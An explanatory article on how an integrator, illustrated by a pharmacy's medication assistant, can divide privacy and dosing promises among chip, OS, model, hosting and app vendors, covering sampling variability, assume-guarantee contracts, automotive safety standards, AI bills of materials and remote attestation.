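# End-to-end guarantees for AI products built by many vendors

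## The layers of an AI product and who controls them

An end-to-end guarantee is a promise about what the user gets from a whole product, whichever companies supplied its parts. AI products tend to have many suppliers. For example, one company designs the phone's chip, another writes the operating system, a third trains the AI model, a fourth runs the model on its own servers, and a fifth writes the app. Each part under a single vendor's control is a layer. The company that combines the layers and sells the product under its own name is the integrator. Customers hold the integrator to its promise about the whole product, even though other companies control most of the layers.

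For example, a pharmacy chain might offer a medication assistant, an Android app in which customers ask about their medicines. The app sends each question to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that writes its reply one fragment at a time. A second company trained the model, which runs on servers the pharmacy rents from a third. The pharmacy promises that the assistant never advises more than the labelled dose and that no vendor can read the conversation. A customer types, "My back still hurts, can I take two more ibuprofen?"

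### From the phone to the network

The chip maker, the phone's manufacturer and Google, which develops Android, all have code on the phone underneath the app. Each can ship an update to that code without asking the pharmacy. The operating system handles the customer's words in readable form as the customer types them, and again when the answer appears on screen. The on-screen keyboard may be yet another company's software. So the privacy promise, taken literally, is in trouble before the question has left the customer's hand. (None of these vendors need be reading anything. The promise was that they can't.)

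The app reached the phone through Google's Play store, which relies on hashes, digital signatures and certificates. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. To make a digital signature, the signer applies a secret key to the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the secret key's owner signed exactly this file. A certificate is a statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, signed by an authority the checker already trusts.

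Google, rather than the pharmacy, often holds the key that signs the pharmacy's app. Under the scheme described in Google's *Use Play App Signing*, Google generates the app's packages from the developer's upload and signs them with a key it keeps. The signature on the phone therefore shows that Google vouched for the package, and the customer must trust that Google built it faithfully from what the pharmacy sent.

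The app is the only layer the pharmacy fully controls. It adds a system prompt before the customer's question. This is a block of standing instructions to the model that the customer normally never sees. The app also wraps the model in a scaffold, ordinary software that looks up the ibuprofen label, splits a task into steps, calls other tools, feeds the results back to the model and screens the reply.

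Small edits at this layer can do a lot of damage. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in the product around the model: a lower default for how much the model reasons before answering, a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning on every turn, and a new system-prompt instruction that capped the length of its messages. Outside developers who called the same models directly saw no such decline. The new instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame. Anthropic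 had both trained the model and written the tool, whereas the pharmacy would have to look for such a fault across several companies.

The app then checks the server's certificate and encrypts the request before sending it over the mobile network, so the carrier handles only encrypted data. The certificate establishes the server's name, but not which software or model it runs. Verifying that requires attestation, a statement signed by the server's hardware.

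### On rented servers

The request becomes readable again at the host, the company whose servers run the model. A different vendor's rule may determine what the host then keeps. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out other companies' models through its Bedrock service, and part of Bedrock's appeal was that prompts and outputs stayed inside AWS and the model's developer never saw them. That changed for Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, when customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, to be stored for 30 days with human review. Security teams got no advance notice, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), and one commenter with health data pointed out that their privacy agreement was with AWS, not Anthropic.

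The arrangement has since changed again. Under the rules in AWS's *Data retention*, nothing goes to the model developer, but Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 normally run only for customers who let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and possibly review them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists an exception for eligible business customers through December 31, 2026. Customers can use the older Claude Opus 4.8 with zero retention. So the pharmacy's privacy promise could be false with one model and closer to true with another on the same host. Zero retention doesn't make the promise fully true, because a conversation that isn't kept could still be read while the server is processing it.

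The host also chooses the software and hardware that run the model. An inference engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp, loads the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) and does the arithmetic. To save memory, the host may quantize the weights, which means storing them at lower precision, such as 4 bits per number instead of 16. The quantized copy often has the same name as the original. The engine runs on chips and drivers from still other vendors, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a driver update alone can change a model's outputs.

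Faults at this level can look to users like a worse model. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from three manufacturers, and in August and September 2025 three bugs, in routing, server configuration and a compiler, made some of its answers worse. One of them affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

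The model developer controls the weights and, often, which model a name refers to. For example, OpenAI's name chat-latest points to whatever model its ChatGPT app currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records four updates to the model behind that name between late June and late November 2026, each with advice to use other models for production work. OpenAI also told developers in 2023 that they could pin a dated version such as gpt-4-0314 and that it would stay stable, in a statement quoted on its developer forum in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore overgeneralize when they write that a business building on a hosted model has no version selector at all.

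Pinning a model version helps, but the developer still decides when to retire that version and can change the software that processes inputs before they reach the model. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault in two models it had released three days earlier and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. That advice would have applied to a medication assistant that reads photos of pill packets. A developer that hosts its own model can also see the conversation. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts and responses.

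The reply travels back through the host, the pharmacy's scaffold and Android, and each has another chance to read or change it.

### Data, software and conduct

The pharmacy's promise that "no vendor can read the conversation" is about how the companies handle data, while its other promise, "never more than the labelled dose", is about conduct, meaning what the product says or does. A third kind of promise, which customers seldom hear, is about which software and model are running.

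Both of the pharmacy's promises depend on that unspoken one. Its test results for dosing advice apply to the configuration it tested, meaning the exact combination of model, settings, serving software, hardware and app instructions. A claim that a server can't leak text is a claim about the program running on that server. The unspoken promise doesn't depend on the other two, though. A customer could have perfect proof that the right model is running on a sealed machine and still not know whether it will recommend taking two more ibuprofen.

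Each kind of promise needs different evidence. Hashes, signatures and attestation suit promises about software, because a file either matches or it doesn't. Promises about data need the same evidence, plus rules on storage and access. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices on servers, combines the two. Promises about conduct rely on testing, which measures how often the promised behavior occurs.

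### Why "never" is hard for a language model

A language model does not look up a stored answer. It assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The inference engine turns the scores into probabilities, usually draws one token at random, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called the sampling temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

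p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a customer-service agent with four possible next steps, to which they give the made-up scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next step | Chance at T = 0.5 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
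| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Denial has by far the lowest score, but its probability never reaches zero. Even at a temperature of 0.5, a business with a million such requests would see several hundred denials. If the model recommended an overdose at that rate, a promise that it never does so would be false. Engines can discard the least likely tokens before the draw, but this helps only when the dangerous token scores low enough to be discarded.

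Setting the temperature to zero, so that the engine always takes the top-scoring token, doesn't reliably make the output even repeatable. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Not every vendor allows the setting either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepts no custom temperature.

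*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured one source of such flips. Engines save time by reusing stored work from earlier requests that began with the same text. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, through eighty multi-step tasks at temperature zero, one request at a time. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched token for token. With it on, 37.4% of task runs differed from the freshly computed version with 16-bit weights, and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. On separate school math problems, some answers flipped from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, which left accuracy about the same, so an average score would have hidden the flips.

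Traffic also affects a model's output, because engines process requests in batches whose size depends on the load. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), calls this the primary reason that hosted models' outputs vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the variation negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Engineers can remove the variation, but the deterministic mode described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) slows the engine by about 34% on average.

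Suppose the pharmacy pays for that. The same question now gets the same answer, but the dosing promise is still statistical because customers ask different questions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal calculate, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of twenty tokens. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, and nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do with the rest. So they test a sample and report how often things went wrong, with a margin of error. The pharmacy can reduce the risk with ordinary code, such as a check in the scaffold that blocks any reply naming a dose above the label. Such a check is exact for the phrasings its programmer thought of, but it could miss a reply like "Same again in an hour should be fine", which doesn't give the dose in milligrams.

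### How far the chain extends

A count of five or six vendors understates how many parties are involved, because each vendor builds on other people's code. Cesarano and Monperrus tried to measure how much. They listed the roles that software plays in an AI system, from data collection through training to serving, and filled them with 48 open-source projects whose production use they could document. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and following the dependencies of those dependencies leads to 11,508 packages. In total, the code comes to about 392 million lines, with nearly four inherited lines for every line in the chosen projects.

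The figure is a rough estimate. It counts the whole stack, some of which the pharmacy would never run because it trains no models, but it omits chip drivers and the indirect dependencies of components in C and C++, two languages common in low-level software. Any one package can affect the privacy promise. In early 2026, for example, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a package that apps use to call models, and it stole cloud credentials and access keys.

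Cesarano and Monperrus name four obstacles to managing all this, including verifiability and traceability. Verifying how a model was trained is hard because two training runs from the same recipe produce different weights, so an outsider can't retrain the model and compare hashes. A matching hash shows only that a file is intact, not that its maker trained it as described. Traceability means being able to find everything built with a flawed component. When researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge image dataset, in 2023, no software tracked which models developers had trained on it.

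Observability fails because AI systems seldom crash when something upstream changes. They keep giving plausible but somewhat worse answers, while the dashboards for speed and errors look normal. Versioning fails because nothing records which parts work together. The pharmacy's system prompt, for example, suits one version of one model, and no tool gives a warning when that version changes. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) expect this to get worse. AI systems already routinely contain dozens of models, often from outside suppliers, and Marino and Lane argue that a system has probably changed by the time a human assessor finishes checking it.

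## Writing a promise that can be divided among vendors

Because the parts keep changing, a promise about the product has to state what it covers and for how long. "The assistant is safe" does neither. Nobody could test it, and the model developer couldn't tell from it what to do differently. To make it testable, the pharmacy has to name a property that either holds or fails, the conditions of use, the failure rate it accepts, the period over which it counts failures, the evidence it will show and the remedy if the promise turns out to be false. With made-up numbers, its two promises might look like this:

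| | Dosing | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No reply recommends or accepts a dose above the maximum on the package label | Once a message leaves the phone, no vendor's staff can obtain its text, and no copy exists an hour after the session ends |
| Conditions of use | Adults asking in English about 200 listed non-prescription medicines, on an unmodified phone | Unmodified phones that still get security updates; the phone's own software is outside the promise |
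| Failure rate | At most 1 session in 100,000 | None allowed |
| Period | Each quarter, starting again whenever the configuration changes | As long as anyone could still hold a copy |
| Evidence | Pharmacists read 300,000 sessions and find no overdose | Attestation of the server's software, retention settings, access records |
| Remedy | The pharmacy switches off dosing answers the same day and contacts affected customers | The pharmacy stops using the vendor and tells customers within three days |

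The privacy promise does not cover the phone because Android made the original version false. It also allows no failures, because one wrong server setting can expose every conversation at once. A failure rate per session would not show that.

The dosing rate the pharmacy can promise depends on how much checking it can do. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a run of 300,000 sessions without an overdose would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99999^300,000 ≈ 0.05), so such a run is decent evidence that the rate is lower. But reading that many sessions at a minute each takes 5,000 hours. Under the privacy promise, the conversations also no longer exist, so the pharmacists would have to read test conversations or those of customers who volunteer, and volunteers may ask different questions from everyone else.

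### Assumptions and guarantees

The pharmacy can't simply hand either promise to a supplier. The model developer has no control over Android, and its model may produce bad advice if the app gives it the wrong label. Each vendor can instead make a promise about its own layer, provided that the other layers do certain things.

Computer scientists worked out how to combine such promises for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, described each program by a pair of assertions and gave rules for deriving the behavior of the whole network from these pairs. In later versions of the method, now called assume-guarantee reasoning, the pair is an assumption A about the program's surroundings and a guarantee G about the program itself. The assumption is needed because no component works in every environment. Abadi and Lamport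 (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, give the example of a circuit whose input wires should carry a 0 or a 1. If a wire carries a voltage halfway between the two, nobody can guarantee the output.

Suppose there are n vendors, and vendor number i promises G_i as long as A_i holds. Let E stand for the conditions of use and P for the promise to the customer. The pharmacy then has two things to check (∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies"):

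E ∧ G_1 ∧ … ∧ G_n ⇒ A_1 ∧ … ∧ A_n

E ∧ G_1 ∧ … ∧ G_n ⇒ P

The top line requires that another vendor's guarantee, or the conditions of use, make each assumption true. Engineers say that the guarantee discharges the assumption. The bottom line requires that the guarantees add up to what the pharmacy told its customers. For the dosing promise, with a sixth company supplying the drug labels, the contracts might be:

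| Vendor | Guarantee | Assumption | Discharged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label supplier | Its record gives the current maximum dose for the product requested | The request names the right product | Pharmacy |
| Pharmacy | The app requests the right product's label, puts it in every prompt and blocks replies that name a higher dose | The label record is correct | Label supplier |
| Model developer | The model recommends no more than the label in its prompt, and this version stays available for a year | The prompt contains the label, and the weights run at 16-bit precision | Pharmacy and host |
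| Host | It runs the agreed version at 16 bits and returns the reply unaltered | The version is still available | Model developer |
| Google | Android shows the reply as the app supplied it | The phone runs genuine Android | Phone maker |
| Phone maker | The phone runs only signed system software | The customer hasn't unlocked the phone | Conditions of use |

The top line holds because every assumption is discharged, but the bottom line doesn't. The right answer for the customer who wants two more ibuprofen depends on how many tablets they have already taken today, and no vendor has guaranteed that the model will have that number. All six companies could meet their guarantees and the assistant could still approve an overdose. The pharmacy can have the app ask about earlier tablets and put the answer in the prompt, or it can limit the promise to customers who say what they have already taken.

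Holes like this are common between manufacturers and their suppliers. In *Contracts for System Design* (2018), Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues describe incomplete conditions of use as a recurrent reason for failures that send a part back and forth along the supply chain. The conditions typically omit failure modes, failure rates and interference through shared resources. Engineers often discover these omissions at integration, when changes are expensive. In a 2008 industry survey they reprint, 63% of integration and testing tasks in car projects ran late, compared with 30% of architecture and specification tasks, although the survey doesn't isolate missing assumptions as the cause.

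Written contracts also make it easier to replace a part. A new part can replace an old one if its contract assumes no more and guarantees no less. When the developer retires a model version, the pharmacy would in principle need to examine only the new model's contract, not the other five. How well this works depends on how accurately the contracts describe the parts.

### When vendors rely on each other

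The pharmacy's guarantee depends on the label supplier's record, and the supplier's guarantee depends on the pharmacy's request. Relying on both is sometimes circular reasoning, though it can look circular even when it isn't.

Abadi and Lamport illustrate the problem with two tiny programs. One keeps copying the number d into c, the other keeps copying c into d, and both numbers start at 0. The first program's contract is that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the second program's contract is the reverse. When the programs run together, both numbers do stay at 0. The same programs also satisfy a second pair of contracts, that c eventually becomes 1, assuming that d eventually does, and the reverse, because each program would copy a 1 if the other produced it. But neither ever produces a 1, so both numbers stay at 0 forever and the combined promise that both become 1 is false.

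The difference is that "always 0" can fail only at a particular moment. The first program to change its number would break its guarantee while the other was still keeping its own, which its contract forbids. This argument doesn't work for "eventually 1", because there is no particular moment at which it fails. Properties that can fail only at some instant are called safety properties. Vendors can soundly rely on each other's safety properties if each guarantee outlasts its assumption by one step, meaning that the guarantee must hold at the start and at each later step if the assumption held up to the step before. Jonsson and Tsay, in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, trace this solution to Misra and Chandy. With this condition, the circular argument becomes an ordinary proof by induction on the steps.

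The contract's wording must also account for the order of events. Abadi and Lamport had earlier used the form "if A, then G", and found that it allows a system to break its guarantee first if its surroundings later break the assumption. Under a vendor contract in that form, a developer's breach on Friday would excuse the host's leak the previous Monday.

The privacy promise could easily have the same problem. Suppose the host agrees to delete a conversation once the model developer has deleted its copy, and the developer agrees to delete once the host has. Both can then keep their copies forever without breaking their promises. A deadline fixes this. If each company must delete within the hour unless the other has already missed its deadline, neither has an excuse when the hour is up.

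Deadlines aren't enough if both vendors promise the same thing. In *A Logical View of Composition*, Abadi and Plotkin prove the circular rule for safety properties, provided that the guarantees constrain separate processes. If the host guarantees that "the conversation stays private" as long as the developer keeps it private, and the developer makes the same promise in return, together they establish only that the conversation stays private if it stays private. Each vendor should instead promise something about the copies and staff it controls.

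### Adding up the failures

So far each guarantee has been either true or false, but for a language model the developer can offer only a rate. Suppose that each of the six vendors breaks its guarantee in at most 1 in 1,000 sessions, counting sessions in which its assumptions held. Suppose also that the pharmacy has closed the hole about earlier tablets. The dosing promise can then fail only in a session where at least one vendor failed. If F_i is the event that vendor i fails,

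P(promise fails) ≤ P(F_1) + P(F_2) + … + P(F_6) ≤ 6/1,000

At a million sessions a day, that allows an average of 6,000 failures a day.

Mathematicians call this the union bound, and it doesn't require the failures to be independent. If each of the six vendors lists the sessions in which it failed, up to 1,000 per million, the merged list has at most 6,000 sessions, and fewer if any session appears on more than one list. With 1,000 failures each, the total would be 1,000 if all six vendors failed in the same sessions, and about 5,985 if their failures were independent, since 1 − 0.999^6 ≈ 0.005985. The bound is therefore only slightly too high when failures are independent, but much too high when they usually coincide.

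Six thousand failures a day is far more than the ten allowed by the pharmacy's target of 1 in 100,000. If the pharmacy divides that target equally, each vendor is allowed 1 failure in 600,000 sessions. By the earlier arithmetic, a vendor would need about 1.8 million sessions without a failure to support that claim. The pharmacy doesn't have to divide the target equally, and it would be sensible to allot most of the allowed failures to the model.

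The pharmacy could also try to reduce the total with the app's dose check. Suppose the model approves an overdose in 1 session in 1,000 and the check misses 1 overdose in 100. Multiplying these rates gives 1 missed overdose in 100,000 sessions. Unlike the sum, this figure is valid only if the pharmacy measured the miss rate on overdoses that this model approves. If most of the model's approvals don't name a dose, the check may catch almost none of them.

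An average can also hide bad days. If traffic is steady, a vendor that works perfectly for 999 days and fails in every session on the thousandth still averages 1 failed session in 1,000. The promise should therefore use an averaging period that is short compared with the time between updates.

All of this arithmetic is void if someone left out an assumption. Suppose nobody wrote down that the model needs 16-bit weights, and the host runs a 4-bit copy. No vendor has broken a contract, but the developer's figure of 1 in 1,000 came from a different configuration. If U is the event that an unwritten assumption is false, the honest bound is

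P(promise fails) ≤ 6/1,000 + P(U)

Here the host uses the 4-bit copy in every session, so P(U) is 1 and the pharmacy can't learn anything about the failure rate from the bound. The actual rate might still be low, but the pharmacy has no grounds for saying so.

### How carmakers divide a promise

Carmakers already build cars with electronics from many suppliers, under an international safety standard, ISO 26262, first published in 2011. A chip company may sell the same general-purpose microcontroller for many cars without knowing any of them in detail. Under the standard, such a part is a "safety element out of context". Its supplier makes assumptions about what the car will require of the part and how the carmaker will use it, builds the part to fit them, and lists them in a safety manual.

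According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, the buyer must then check that the assumed safety requirements match the car's real ones and that the assumptions of use hold. If they don't, the buyer adds another safety measure or finds a different part. The buyer must also follow the manual's instructions and justify any departure from them.

ZVEI works through the software for a steering lock, which must never engage while the car is moving. The software gets the car's speed from another control unit over the car's internal network. If that signal wrongly read zero while the car was moving, the steering would lock. The engineers add a rule that the software may accept a zero only when the message passes its integrity checks. They also ask the designers of the whole system for a speed signal that meets the standard's strictest safety level,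 which turns an unstated assumption about someone else's part into a written requirement.

For made-to-order parts, the carmaker and the supplier sign a development interface agreement, which sets out who does what. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) extends the rules on customers and suppliers to every level of the supply chain, including subcontractors' subcontractors. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes the practice from Ford's side. The agreement fixes who writes each document, when the other side gets it, how closely the other side reviews it, and whether the supplier hands it over or only shows it on the supplier's premises. According to slides from the German research organization Fraunhofer, each company names a safety manager. The carmaker also sends a team to assess the supplier's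 work, and the team can recommend rejecting it.

Much of this would suit AI products. A model developer could publish a safety manual listing the precision, prompt format and languages it tested, and integrators could check their products against it. The rule about showing documents on site might appeal to developers that don't want their internal tests to circulate. But a pharmacy that rents a model on standard terms has far less power than Ford to demand any of this.

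### A safety manual for a language model

In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues rewrite out-of-context assumptions as explicit contracts and try the method on a component that positions the lifting arm in two construction machines. They separate strong contracts, which must hold wherever the part is used, from weak ones, which apply only in particular settings. A strong contract for a language model might limit the length of the input. Weak contracts might state one dosing error rate for 16-bit weights and another for 4-bit weights. Šljivo and colleagues also attach test results to the guarantees they support and record the test conditions as assumptions. For a language model, the tested configuration would be the assumption.

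That last step helps with the biggest difference between a model and a car part. The designers of a steering lock chose its inputs and can list what it depends on, but nobody can make such a list for a language model by inspecting its weights. Even Anthropic at first missed how a limit on message length affected its own coding tool. A developer that can't list every dependency can still name the exact configuration it tested and limit its guarantee to that configuration. This is safe but restrictive, because each change to the prompt voids the guarantee until someone repeats the tests.

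The car standard has no ready answer for a model that works as designed and still gives bad advice. It covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO explicitly leaves out nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. An overdose recommendation can come from intact weights on a healthy server. (Carmakers deal with that kind of hazard under a separate standard, ISO 21448.)

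Unused functions are another difficulty. A general-purpose part often includes code that a particular car doesn't need, and under ISO 26262 the buyer can comply by making sure that code stays switched off. The pharmacy needs only a small part of what its model can do. It can instruct the model to discuss only medicines, but this restriction depends on the model following the instruction, and its behavior is already in doubt. No one can remove the model's other abilities the way an engineer removes a software module.

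Even the failure rate means something different for a model than for hardware. ZVEI advises against assigning failure probabilities to software because software, unlike hardware, doesn't wear out. A software fault either violates a safety requirement or it doesn't. Model weights don't wear out either. A model's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 reflects the random draw of tokens and, above all, the mix of questions in the test. If parents start asking about children's syrup, the rate can change overnight even if no layer changes. The written assumptions should therefore include the mix of questions, which only the pharmacy can monitor.

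### Records of what is in the product

Some of these assumptions can go into records that a computer checks. A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their origins, and an AI bill of materials adds datasets, training code, weights and settings. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version in which vendors hash and sign each item and link it to the items it came from, so that a buyer can trace a running system back to its training data. Safronov and colleagues compare this with model cards, which developers write about their own models and nobody has to verify. They also argue that the AI extensions of two established formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, don't cryptographically tie a model's weights to the data and code behind them.

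Such links would let a vendor find every recorded model trained on a dataset that later turns out to be contaminated, as LAION-5B did. But TAIBOM doesn't yet have a procedure for withdrawing the signatures. It also relies on honest signers, since a developer can validly sign a false statement.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) comes closer to a written assumption. It proposes a release record that includes the permissions a model needs, such as network and file access, in a form that software can enforce. An automatic gate checks the record and admits, quarantines or blocks the model. A developer could add "weights at 16 bits" to the same record. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor (hidden behavior triggered by a rare phrase in the input).

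With several vendors, someone also has to combine the records. Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, define a proof A(S) for a set of components S and require that proofs for two sets combine into a proof for both:

A(S_1 ∪ S_2) = A(S_1) ⊕ A(S_2)

The symbol ⊕ stands for some cryptographic way of merging proofs. Sun and Evans's main example is a Merkle tree. A computer hashes each component, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left that depends on every component. Sun and Evans want vendors to be able to add a component without redoing the whole proof, but one version of their tree sorts the hashes first so that order doesn't matter. A new hash near the front of the sorted list then shifts all the later pairs, and the computer has to redo most of the work.

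A combined hash identifies the parts but doesn't show that they work well together. For example, a 4-bit model and a system prompt written for the 16-bit version still produce a valid hash. The records also leave out most of what the dosing promise depends on, including the mix of questions and the tablets a customer has already taken. And they describe only what each vendor released. The model that serves the pharmacy's customers runs on a machine the pharmacy doesn't control, so the pharmacy needs evidence from that machine to find out whether it is running the recorded version.

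## Proving what software is running, and how far the proof holds

Remote attestation provides evidence from the server's processor about which software is running, so the pharmacy's promise doesn't have to depend on what the host says. The processor signs a statement about the software it has loaded, and someone elsewhere checks that statement before trusting the server.

The statement would be of little use if the host could read or change the program afterwards, as it can on an ordinary rented server. A cloud host usually divides a physical machine into several virtual machines, which work like separate computers. The hypervisor, the program that creates them, can read all of their memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the machine's owner and from other software. The kind that suits AI best is the confidential virtual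 machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the hypervisor can't get. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a TEE also switches off the debugging tools that an operator could use to watch or alter the program.

### The parties to an attestation

The usual names for the parties come from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023 as RFC 9334. It's an informational document, so it fixes a vocabulary but no message format. In the pharmacy's case, the roles might fall like this:

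| Role | Job | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own software | The rented server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | Intel or AMD for the processor, NVIDIA for the graphics chip |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes that approved software should have | Whoever built the server's software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a signed result | A checking service, or a program the pharmacy runs |
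| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The model developer's key service, and the pharmacy's app |

One company can hold several of these roles. If the host runs the server, supplies the reference values and operates the verifier, the pharmacy still has to take the host's word for what software is running, despite the cryptography.

### From power-on to a signed report

A server starts in stages. Code built into the hardware starts the firmware, which starts a small program called the bootloader, which starts the core of the operating system. The operating system then starts the inference engine. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and records the hash before running it, so no program has to record its own hash. If someone has tampered with the bootloader, for example, the firmware records the altered bootloader's hash before the bootloader runs.

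The hashes go into a measurement register, a protected piece of memory. Later stages can add to the register but can't overwrite it. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* gives the rule for adding (∥ means joining two strings end to end):

MR_new = hash(MR_old ∥ hash(measured data))

Suppose the register starts at 0 and the server loads firmware F, bootloader B and inference engine E. With h for the hash function, the register ends up at

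h(h(h(0 ∥ h(F)) ∥ h(B)) ∥ h(E))

If the host swaps in an altered engine that saves conversations, the register gets a different value. The altered engine can add further entries, but it can't remove its own. To reach the expected value, it would have to find data that produces that value when hashed with the register's current one, and nobody has a practical way to do that. Loading the same parts in a different order also changes the value.

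A routine firmware patch also changes the register's final value, so it is awkward to base a rule on that value. Servers therefore keep an event log that lists each item they loaded. The log can be kept in ordinary storage, because the verifier recomputes the register from it and compares the result with the signed value. If the two match, the verifier can apply rules to individual entries. For example, it might accept either of two firmware versions but only one version of the engine.

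The register covers only what the boot process hashes. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers gaps in this coverage perhaps the most likely way for the scheme to fail, since an attacker can exploit them without breaking any cryptography. The gaps are usually in the settings. If the inference engine has an option to log every prompt, the engine's hash is the same whether the option is on or off, so the boot process must also hash the settings file. The firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such omissions in its security review of WhatsApp's private AI service.

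When someone asks for evidence, the processor puts the register values and its firmware version into a report and signs it. The report also includes a nonce, an unpredictable number that the checker has just sent, so the checker knows that the processor signed the report after the nonce arrived. Otherwise, the host could save a good report, load different software and send the old report again. A signed timestamp is an alternative, but it needs a clock that the host can't adjust, and many TEEs don't have one.

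A nonce shows that a report was signed recently, but the measurements in the report may be much older than the signature, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. A server that booted in March can sign a new report today about what it loaded in March. The report will look the same even if an attacker has taken over the running system since then.

The signature also has to lead back to someone the checker already trusts. In an Intel TDX server, the processor derives a key from secrets that Intel fused into the chip. That key signs a second key, which signs the report, and Intel issues a certificate for the first key. The chip and Intel's key form the root of trust, where the checks end and the pharmacy has to trust that Intel certifies only keys inside genuine chips and that no copies of those keys exist elsewhere. Anyone who had a certified key could sign reports about any software, even without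 owning a chip.

A customer can't tell from the product name alone whose key that is. Google Cloud rents out three kinds of confidential virtual machine. With Intel TDX, Intel's hardware records all the software that loads and signs the record. With AMD SEV-SNP, AMD's processor does this for the firmware, and a virtual security chip run by Google's hypervisor normally does it for everything loaded later. With AMD's older SEV, Google's virtual chip does all of it, and AMD's hardware only encrypts the memory. A pharmacy that wants proof independent of Google can get all of it from TDX, part of it from SEV-SNP and none of it from SEV.

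### Checking before releasing a key

The verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the nonce. It also checks that the chip's firmware has no known vulnerabilities and that the measurements match the reference values. If everything passes, it signs an attestation result, which is commonly delivered in one of two ways. In the passport model, the server gets the result from the verifier and shows it to each relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and sends it to a verifier it chooses. With the passport model, the verifier doesn't have to handle a request for every customer, but the pharmacy has to accept a verifier that the server also uses.

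Attestation protects nothing unless a server that fails the check is denied something it needs. The standard solution is to withhold a decryption key. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind many of the standards, warns that a verifier adds no security if it only writes its findings to a log nobody reads.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes how this works for model weights. The model developer encrypts the weights, gives the host only the encrypted file, and writes a policy listing the acceptable software measurements. After the server boots, it sends its evidence to a key-release service, which holds the decryption key and releases it to the server only if the evidence fits the policy. The weights become readable only inside the TEE, so the host can copy the encrypted file or switch the server off, but it can't read the weights.

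The pharmacy's app can treat the customer's question in the same way. It sends a nonce and gets back a report containing the measurements and a public key that the TEE generated. If the report passes, the app encrypts the question with that key. If the key weren't in the report, the host could forward a genuine report from a machine that would pass and receive the question on another. The host can still run an unprotected copy of the service on another virtual machine, but that copy can't decrypt the question.

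The pharmacy should do its own check even though the developer has already done one. The developer checks that nobody can steal the weights, and an inference engine that keeps every conversation might still pass that check.

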